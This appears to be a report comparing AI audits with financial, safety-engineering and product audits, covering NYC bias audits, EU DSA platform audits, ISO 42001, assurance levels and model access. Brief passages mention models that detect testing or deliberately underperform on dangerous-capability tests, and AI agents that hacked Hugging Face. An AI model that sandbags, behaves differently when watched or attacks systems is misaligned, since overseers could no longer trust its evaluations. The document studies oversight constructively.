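The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Suppose the firm wrote 100 questions and reworded each 30 times. If the versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the firm has in effect run only 100 trials. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The trials are unrepresentative if real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the firm's doctors do, or if the model detects that it is being tested. Running more trials of the same kind would not fix either problem.

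If a software company makes a profit of $2 million, an error of 0.1% is $2,000, and no reasonable investor would care unless it pointed to something worse. Financial auditors can also use small samples because they know which items are large. The PCAOB tells them to consider individually checking any item where an error could by itself exceed the tolerable limit. Errors in the remaining items then matter only in total. An auditor of an AI system can't pick out the dangerous conversations in advance because they haven't happened yet.

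Financial auditors' tolerance for lapses in a control doesn't suit AI audits well either. A manager who forgets to approve 5% of invoices may do little harm. But if a filter misses 5% of requests for help with a biological weapon, an attacker can keep trying. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%.

An auditor can still do better than asking 3,000 random questions, for example by concentrating on the topics where a failure would be most harmful. Real use also supplies far more data than any test. Model X would answer three million medical questions in three days. The developer could monitor the answers if it could reliably recognise dangerous ones, but patients would already have received any bad advice.

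*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) proposes that auditors quantify the uncertainty for each criterion. An auditor would then report, for example, a failure rate "below 0.1%, with 95% confidence" instead of "no failures". The paper counts an audit as a success if the findings help the developer produce a model that passes. Outside readers should be more cautious about such a pass, because a developer that trains a model on the auditor's findings may fix little beyond the tested cases.

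### The expectation gap

In 1974 Carl Liggio, a lawyer at the accounting firm Arthur Young, coined the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors and readers expect of an audit. ACCA's *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019) reports a survey of 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. About 35% expected auditors to detect and report every fraud, and 55% agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their jobs properly.

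According to the IAASB, a company's managers and board are primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. The financial auditor aims for reasonable assurance that fraud has not made the accounts materially wrong. An auditor can therefore give a clean opinion to a company where a cashier stole $5,000, or to one whose business model is about to fail. Auditors have also missed material frauds, as at Wirecard. The IAASB's revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Under it, auditors must do more work on fraud and cannot use the inherent limits of an audit to justify accepting weak evidence, but they still provide only reasonable assurance.

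The survey probably exaggerates the public's ignorance. Only 34% of respondents correctly identified what an auditor does, and in the UK 25% did, no better than guessing among the four options. But two of the options differed mainly in whether an auditor "gives an opinion" or "verifies" that the accounts contain no material mistakes, a distinction that matters most to accountants. Knowing what an auditor does did seem to lower expectations. Of those who chose the correct answer, 46% accepted that auditors can't always find material fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought auditors verify the accuracy of the accounts.

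ACCA divides the gap into three parts, and each has a likely counterpart in AI:

- The *knowledge gap* is the difference between what people think auditors do and what they actually do. A customer who hears that an outside firm audited Model X may assume that it tested for every danger, when it only checked one statement about biology.
- The *performance gap* is the difference between what auditors do and what their standards require. Inspectors of financial audits publish the faults they find, which most often concern estimates and tests of internal controls. Nobody can measure this gap for AI until auditors have standards to fall short of.
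- The *evolution gap* is the difference between what auditors are supposed to do and what the public wants. In the survey, 70% wanted audits to develop so that they prevent company failures. Many people will presumably want AI audits to prevent disasters.

ACCA says some accountants have used the public's ignorance as an excuse to resist change, and it rejects that excuse. AI auditors shouldn't use it either. If most readers take "audited" to mean "safe", an explanation on page 40 of the report won't correct them, so the developer's announcement should state the audit's limits next to its conclusion.

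*Auditing of AI* uses the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of financial auditing as a "ritual of verification". It argues that regular, transparent procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests, even if an audit can't remove every risk. Such procedures can also build that trust when the auditor has checked very little.

### What AI auditors can borrow from accountants

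Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's secrets, such as salaries, contracts and unannounced deals, and publish only their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an AI audit team could sign a restrictive confidentiality agreement and read the most sensitive information about a model on the developer's premises.

Audits of internal control may be the most useful part of financial auditing to borrow. Under the PCAOB's rules, a company can have a material weakness in its controls even when its accounts are correct. Suppose the developer of Model X requires its head of safety to approve every release, but the chief executive can overrule the decision without leaving a record. This is a serious weakness even if every release so far has been harmless. An auditor could look for it by comparing the dates of approvals and releases, and by asking staff what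 happened when the two executives disagreed. The auditor wouldn't need to understand how the model works, and the finding would probably stay valid longer than a test result, since companies change their procedures less often than their models. A good procedure is not enough, though, because the head of safety might follow it perfectly and still approve a release based on a bad test.

Accountants also separate error from fraud. One of the developers in the earlier example left its ten most successful participants out of the biology trial. If this happened because a junior analyst misread the protocol, the auditor can correct the figure and move on, but if a manager did it to get below the 10% limit, the auditor has to ask what else the manager changed. The SEC staff say that companies and auditors should not assume an intentional misstatement is immaterial, even if it is small, because managers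 presumably thought it would matter to investors.

Auditors need different methods to look for fraud because companies can conceal it. The IAASB's revised standard requires auditors to understand the company's whistleblower programme and to design procedures that aren't biased towards confirming what managers say. Even so, Brundage and colleagues consider financial audits weak at detecting deliberate fraud. They conclude that an AI audit should either state that it doesn't cover some kinds of deception or be funded for unusually deep access and testing.

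Unlike a financial auditor, an AI auditor also has to consider that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The developer's report would then be wrong even if nobody at the company had made a mistake or lied.

Accountants have learned that a checklist can't replace professional judgement. If the auditor of Model X always asks the same 3,000 questions, the developer will make sure the model answers those well. Brundage and colleagues would combine standard evidence requirements with the auditor's own view of the larger risks. The drawback is that two competent auditors may disagree, and readers will find it harder to compare their reports.

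### Safety engineering, penetration testing and product testing

A company that loses money every year can still get a clean audit opinion if it reports the losses accurately. Similarly, a developer could get a clean opinion for an accurate report on a dangerous model. This is the best argument for looking beyond accounting to fields that examine whether a system is safe. AI auditors already do this to some extent. *AI auditing* (2024) notes that some audits of language models resemble security audits, while audits of online platforms draw on social science.

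Safety engineers, who work on aircraft and nuclear plants, start from a possible accident and work back to its causes. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, because parts that each work as designed can still cause a disaster together. They then write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case for Model X, they would have to explain why a 6% improvement in a trial on harmless tasks means that the model wouldn't help much with a real weapon. An accountant could confirm the 6% without addressing that question. Engineers also study near-misses, so they would want to know about a jailbreak (a trick to get past a model's safeguards) that a developer caught before it caused harm.

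Aviation has an exceptional safety record, but two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. By then the US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification in 2020. Better engineering methods are therefore no substitute for independence, even in aviation, where engineers understand their machines much better than AI developers understand theirs.

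Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems. This approach suits claims about misuse and theft, because real attackers don't follow a checklist either and may combine several small weaknesses to get in. The testers usually work with the company to fix what they find and then test again. A successful break-in proves that the defences are inadequate against someone of similar skill, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they are adequate. The tester's report goes to the client, whereas a financial auditor's opinion is meant for outsiders.

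Product testing comes closest to what a consumer wants from an AI audit. Miles Brundage, lead author of the proposal for frontier AI audits, makes this comparison in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). Someone who buys a vacuum cleaner can rely on independent laboratories to have tested its battery for fire risk. The safety mark of UL, a testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. In the EU, manufacturers can declare many products safe themselves, but they must test them against agreed standards, keep the documentation and accept legal responsibility. Riskier products need an outside assessor, and regulators can order recalls.

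The comparison works best for a narrow AI product with a settled purpose, such as a voice agent that takes payments. A battery can catch fire in a limited number of ways, and the next one off the production line is nearly identical. A general-purpose model can fail in many more ways, and its developer may change it next week. Recalls would be easier for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it in minutes, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

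The choice of audit method should depend on the claim being checked. Accountants are well placed to check whether a developer reported its trial honestly and followed its own release procedure. Penetration testers can test whether the safeguards stop a determined attacker, and safety engineers can judge whether the trial provides any evidence about a real weapon. Few people can do all of this. Brundage told Kahn that he would like to see "dream teams" that combine staff from audit firms, penetration testing companies and AI safety non-profits, perhaps with an academic. Such a team would still need to state which members' conclusions its final opinion rests on, because good records can't make up for a safeguard that the testers easily broke.

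## Criteria and scope: what the auditor checks against

Before an accountant or a penetration tester can audit Model X, somebody has to set the criteria and the scope. The criteria are the benchmarks the auditor judges the subject against, such as the 10% limit in the biology trial. The scope is what the audit covers and leaves out.

Either the criteria or the scope can make a true conclusion misleading. Suppose the developer raises its limit from 10% to 30% a month before the audit. The auditor carefully repeats the trial, measures an improvement of 22%, and reports that Model X stays below the limit. The report is correct, but the same model would have exceeded the limit a month earlier. A narrow scope can also mislead. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if an assessment leaves out major risks, customers might mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs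 Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. The concern still applies to LRQA's review of Krew's governance, which a reader could mistake for a verdict on Krew's voice agent.

People who ask for an audit may want to know whether the company did what it said, whether it meets an external standard, or whether the system is safe. Most readers want to know about safety, but most existing audits check promises or standards, and a company can meet both while its system is unsafe. For example, the developer of Model X might run its trial exactly as promised and hold a certificate for its management system, yet the model might still help an amateur build a weapon because the trial's stand-in tasks were a poor measure of that risk.

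### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, made New York City the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law is a good test case for audit criteria because its main measure is simple to calculate, requiring only a single division.

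Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a bank, and its software passes 400 of the men (40%) and 280 of the women (28%) on to a recruiter. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest one, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a court could find discrimination at a ratio above 0.8 or none at a ratio below it. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The bank has to publish the 0.70, but it can then truthfully say that it complied with the audit requirement.

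When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants might be interviewing 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

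The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees, so a program that chose people at random would score close to 1.0.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits under the law that they could find up to November 2024. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. The law allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant result. It also allows employers that use the same software to pool their data, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Audits of one vendor's tools posted by JetBlue,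 Pfizer and others contained so many identical figures that the researchers thought they probably came from the same analysis.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the ratio leaves these people out. Suppose the bank's software had selected 360 of the 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.90, but another 200 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 200 were women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 360 out of 1,200, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share was 28%.

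Auditors interpreted even this simple formula differently. The auditor divides by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

### Who has to publish an audit

The law's scope has been a bigger problem than the calculations it requires. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

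*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what this meant for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

Outsiders can count the employers that comply with the law, but they can't tell how many of the roughly 95% with no audit on their websites were breaking it. Such an employer might not use this kind of software, might have decided that its software is out of scope, or might have done an audit and kept it private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and other employers may behave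 differently.

The audits that employers published were mostly favourable, with only nine of the study's 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger and later collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Their figure is higher partly because it counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit may contain dozens of ratios. Employers choose which audits to post, so neither figure describes hiring software in general. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

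Not publishing an audit may be a rational choice for the client. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for failing to publish at $547,500 a year, and an applicant who sues for discrimination could use a published ratio of 0.70 as evidence. The company also pays for the audit and decides for itself whether the law requires one.

The city did little to check those decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17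 potential violations in the same audits.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits. The department had taken its 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it examined only employers that had already published something. An employer that wrongly decided the law did not apply to it would not have been on the lists.

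The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more rigorously and to ask for demonstrations of the software, but it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Few applicants are likely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

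### Audits of very large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much wider scope than Local Law 144, and companies have less say over whether it applies. Once the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the auditor checks the service against all of the Act's duties on transparency and risk, and against any voluntary codes of conduct the company has signed under the Act.

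For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or declines to conclude, much as an accountant disclaims an opinion. Google notes in its response to its second audit that anything other than a plain "positive" should come with recommendations and, where applicable, a timetable. The auditor normally gives an overall opinion as well.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself.

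| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

Despite this improvement, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion in 2025. Each service has dozens of duties, and one failure has usually been enough to make the overall opinion negative. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received positive opinions throughout. Snapchat's overall opinion was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

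Ranking the platforms by these results would be misleading. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. That share may be inflated, because in the second round its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion for every duty in the article. X had no negative opinions on individual duties in 2025, but its overall opinion was negative because the Commission was investigating it on so many points. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram faced the same kind of problem and gave no overall opinion.

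The percentages in the table also exclude every duty on which the auditor declined to conclude. In the first round, FTI Consulting audited X and gave it negative opinions on managing risks. X then hired BDO, which followed an industry group's advice to withhold judgement on anything under investigation (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The negative opinions therefore disappeared from the figures, although no one had found that X had improved.

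Auditors defend such gaps by saying that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that Article 37 doesn't let them skip a duty for this reason, and that an audit matters most where a regulator already suspects a problem. If the available evidence is sufficient, an auditor can also give an opinion based on it and say that the Commission may know more.

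### Duties without a usable benchmark

Auditors were toughest where the law was specific. Article 16(5) drew the most negative opinions in 2025, with auditors failing 43% of the services on it. It requires a platform to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors can check this by reading a notice to see whether it explains how to appeal.

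Articles 34 and 35 are much harder to audit. They require platforms to identify, assess and reduce "systemic risks" to things such as fundamental rights, public debate and public health, and Albert points out that there are no settled benchmarks for doing this well. In the first round, auditors mostly checked that a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, at least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do the extra risk assessment required before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. None of the three said that a particular feature should have had one, because they would first have had to decide what "critical" means.

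Many auditors let the company decide what unclear legal terms meant. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" of unclear terms where Meta had supplied one. Holznagel found that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined a "timely" response to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. It defined users who "frequently" post illegal content as those with seven infringements in a year, and it blocks them for 24 hours when they reach that number. Both definitions may be defensible, and publishing them at least lets outsiders object. But when an auditor accepts them without comment, a positive opinion means that Facebook complied with its own interpretation of the law.

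An auditor who doesn't interpret a duty can also overlook a failure. Article 38 requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version didn't stay switched on. EY didn't raise this, perhaps because it hadn't considered whether an option that keeps resetting meets the requirement. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a rule about labelling influencers' advertisements and found that auditors had judged all of them compliant, despite apparently interpreting the rule differently.

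For AI, the most worrying gap is in the assurance given on algorithms. EY said in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms may not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other audits. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since the possibility that an algorithm doesn't work as intended is a reason to test it.

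FTI's audit of X suggests that auditors could do more under the same law. FTI ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms of service were "clear" and "plain", and it disclosed the benchmark. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI gave X a negative opinion for treating this policy purely as a safeguard without considering that it might also create risks. FTI's reasoning is easier to check, but the number of failures it found doesn't prove that its audit was better, because X may have been less compliant than other platforms.

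In July 2025 the Commission filled one of the gaps by publishing guidelines on what Article 28 means when it requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect children. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that, under the guidelines, asking users to state their own age is no longer enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but an auditor can ask a company to follow them or explain why it hasn't.

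According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), the third round of reports began to appear in late 2026, and most companies now compare their child protection measures with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that users would move to less safe sites. Its auditor, again FTI, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Because the auditor was the same, its approach may explain the result as much as the guidelines do. Scott and Jahangir caution that even these documents don't address whether the companies are keeping users safe.

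### ChatGPT joins the regime

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It is the first AI chatbot to be designated, and its reported 159 million monthly users in the EU are more than three times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so nobody has audited ChatGPT under the Act yet. Services designated in 2024 published their first audits in late 2025 at the earliest, so ChatGPT's will probably not appear before late 2027.

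Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be settled only as the Commission supervises the service. The choice of audit criteria will be one of the harder questions. An auditor can check ChatGPT's terms of service much as it would check Google Search's. But if ChatGPT encourages a user's delusions or gives bad medical advice, the auditor would most obviously consider this under the systemic risk duties, where auditors have had the least guidance.

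X's latest risk assessment shows how a company can narrow the scope of an audit before it begins. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it treated the risk as coming mostly from content made elsewhere. An auditor who only checked that X had a countermeasure for every risk it listed could miss images made by X's own product.

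### Certificates for management systems and controls

A company can also choose to be judged against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard released in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures the organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess its AI's risks and possible effects on people, act on what it finds, and regularly review whether its procedures work. A certification auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to check that the organisation does these things.

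The standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice. Suppose the developer of Model X estimates that one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, discusses this at a minuted meeting, and accepts the risk. A certification auditor might object if nobody had assessed the risk or if the decision broke the company's own rules. If the process was sound, the developer can keep its certificate even though the model still gives dangerous answers.

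The certificate is still useful, because a company that records its incidents and assigns someone to fix them will probably correct more of its mistakes than one that doesn't, and an outside buyer can't easily check whether a company does this. But the buyer should read the scope first. The company decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a certificate for the team that sells Model X to hospitals may not cover the team that trains it. The company may also leave out some of the standard's recommended controls if it gives reasons.

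SOC 2 examinations are similar in this respect. An accountant checks a service provider's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The examination always covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In the more demanding version, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. For Krew's voice agent, a SOC 2 report might confirm that only authorised staff can listen to recordings of customers' calls. The examination would not normally test what the agent tells customers.

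A newer scheme is meant to cover both. The AICPA and AIUC, the organisation behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, have announced a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. Desai describes the AIUC-1 part as quarterly technical testing of the agents. A tester might, for instance, try to trick Krew's agent into revealing another customer's balance. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know than a check of the company's paperwork. Quarterly retesting is frequent for a certification, but a company can change its agent the day after a test, so a buyer would need to know which changes trigger a new test. The buyer should also ask what the tester tried, since an agent that protects account balances may still give bad advice about debt.

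### Audits against a developer's own framework

None of these schemes sets a limit on how much a frontier model may help someone build a biological weapon. The most detailed limits are often in developers' own safety frameworks, which Brundage and colleagues propose including among auditors' criteria.

The framework alone gives an auditor plenty to check. Suppose the developer of Model X promises to run its biology trial before every major release, to hold back any model that exceeds the 10% limit until it has better safeguards, and to have its head of safety approve the decision. The auditor can compare the dates of the trial and the release, recalculate the result, confirm whether the safeguards exist, and look for the approval. Outsiders can rarely do any of this. A developer that knows someone will check is also less likely to skip a trial when a competitor is about to launch.

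However, the developer writes the criteria it is audited against. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that improves participants' performance by more than 10%, then releases one that improves it by 11%. Another promises to "carefully consider biological risks before release", meets to carefully consider a model that improves performance by 35%, and releases it. An auditor who checks only whether each company kept its promise would have to fail the first and pass the second, although the second model is probably much more dangerous. If customers and investors reward clean reports, developers will learn to make vaguer promises.

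A precise framework can still be weak. It might set the limit at 60%, omit cyber-attacks, or apply only to "major" releases and let the developer decide which releases are major. An outsider who found no trial for a new model then could not tell whether the developer had broken its promise. The Cornell students had the same problem with New York's employers. A framework that covers only public releases would also miss models that the developer uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover these models because they can cause harm even if they are never released.

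Accountants have a partial answer. The IAASB doesn't accept vague expectations as criteria, so a practitioner should refuse to give assurance on whether a company "carefully considered" something. It also requires criteria to be complete, which should rule out some frameworks with serious omissions. A limit of 60% is harder to reject on these grounds because it is clear. In such cases the auditor needs permission to criticise the framework itself. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming that a company passed the tests it chose.

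The White House accord leaves this open. Desai objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence means, so two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. The same could happen if one auditor reports only that a developer followed its framework and another also reports whether the framework was adequate.

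### Should the criteria be loose?

There are good reasons not to fix detailed criteria for AI yet. A test for dangerous models written into law in 2023 would probably be irrelevant to today's models. Fixed numbers also become targets. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and software developers have strong incentives to aim for an impact ratio of 0.8, even though it is only a rule of thumb, and that they can do so without making hiring any fairer. An auditor with more freedom can pursue a risk nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

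Holznagel adds that disagreement between auditors can be useful. Lower courts often read a new law differently at first, and their arguments help settle on a sensible meaning. The Digital Services Act gives this view some support. Its text on protecting children was vague, so in the first round of audits companies and auditors had to work out for themselves what it required. The Commission then published guidelines without having to amend the law.

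When the criteria are loose, someone has to decide what they mean. In New York, employers decided whether the law applied to them, and most of those who replied to the researchers decided that it didn't. In the EU, auditors could have interpreted the law themselves, but most accepted the platforms' definitions or only checked procedures. Disagreement between auditors helps only if they publish their reasoning. The auditors of the eight platforms with influencers didn't explain in their reports how they understood the rule, so they could hardly have learned from each other.

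A law can leave the standard open and still require the auditor to write down its own interpretation before testing starts, publish it, and explain any difference from the company's. This would make some audits harder to compare, and a cautious auditor might still adopt the company's definition with a short justification, but readers could at least dispute that justification. Legislators can also set some criteria without predicting what future models will be able to do. For example, they can require an auditor to report which version it tested, how much data was missing, and how many participants the developer left out of the trial.

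## Levels of assurance and the access they require

Two auditors can check the same claim against the same criteria with different degrees of thoroughness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined one model at two very different depths.

In September 2026, METR studied a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 through an API, which let it send the model questions and receive answers. Anthropic also gave METR some information about the model. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. By the time METR's summary of this work came out in November, METR had finished a deeper assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and it referred readers to that assessment for a fuller picture. Someone who knew only that METR had "evaluated" the model couldn't tell which of the two assessments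 was meant.

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how deep an audit went. Accountants use two levels, limited and reasonable assurance. In both schemes, the level describes the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is favorable, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### The four levels

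| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API; written statements from the company | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
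| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model in full; any system, decision or employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of hardware and sites | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume that somebody starts investing heavily in the necessary technology soon.

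To compare the levels of assurance, suppose the developer of Model X has four problems. The model writes working attack code in response to ordinary requests. The developer left the ten most successful participants out of the results of its biology trial. It has also trained a second, stronger model without disclosing it, and someone at the company has altered the logs to hide that training.

An AAL-1 auditor would probably find only the attack code. At this level auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, spend a limited time trying to bypass the safeguards, read what the company gives them and interview a few key staff about who reports to whom. They can spot a glaring gap between a company's policies and its paperwork, but they take most of its statements at face value. They would also miss an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out. A typical conclusion is that three weeks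 of testing through an API produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyber-attack. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit.

Auditors would probably discover the missing participants at AAL-2, where they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read logs, and compare release checklists with what staff remember. They use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. Such an auditor might report that it reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its release procedure for this model. But because auditors check only a sample of the records, they won't learn of the second model if it appears in none of the ones they chose.

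At AAL-3, auditors would look for the second model through "compute accounting", which means tracking how the company used its computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its declared projects account for 70, the auditors ask about the other 30. They also watch major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. The auditors could then report that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. But the method depends on honest monitoring data, so a reader who believes the company would cheat at every opportunity couldn't rely on the audit when the stakes are very high.

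AAL-4 is for readers who worry that a company might alter its logs. Several teams with no shared dependencies inspect the chips directly, take some apart to look for tampering, arrive unannounced and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Altered logs would then conflict with other evidence. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control, and think the United States and China might need it to verify each other's commitments on AI safety. Auditors might conclude, for example, that hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that a company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat. A new method of cheating could still go undetected.

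Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies at the front.

### Pilots and costs since January 2026

When the proposal appeared, Brundage said in *The Launch of AVERI* that his new institute planned pilot audits. No one appears to have published an audit labelled AAL-2 since then, but METR has been getting the kind of access AAL-2 requires. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. To reach AAL-2, an auditor would also have to repeat some of a company's own tests and check that the tested model matches the one in use.

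The cost figures are loose estimates and may be too low for work that involves reading a lot of logs. In August 2026, METR published its investigation of an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used AI to read the agents' transcripts, of which there were about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), this took roughly $400,000 in API credits. That would use up most of the budget for an AAL-1 audit before staff costs. A routine audit would usually involve less reading than an investigation of a hack, but the higher levels require continuous monitoring, which also produces a lot of text.

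### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers, and sometimes also the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers). *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. *White-box* access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

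Each kind of access supports a different claim about Model X. A black-box evaluator might report that the model, with its filters off, produced no working attack code in 500 attempts. A grey-box evaluator could say that the model assigned a probability below 1% to the correct answer to a dangerous question. A white-box evaluator could say that Model X stayed below the 10% limit even after two weeks of extra training in biology. This claim matters most if the developer plans to let people download the model, because anyone could then do the extra training.

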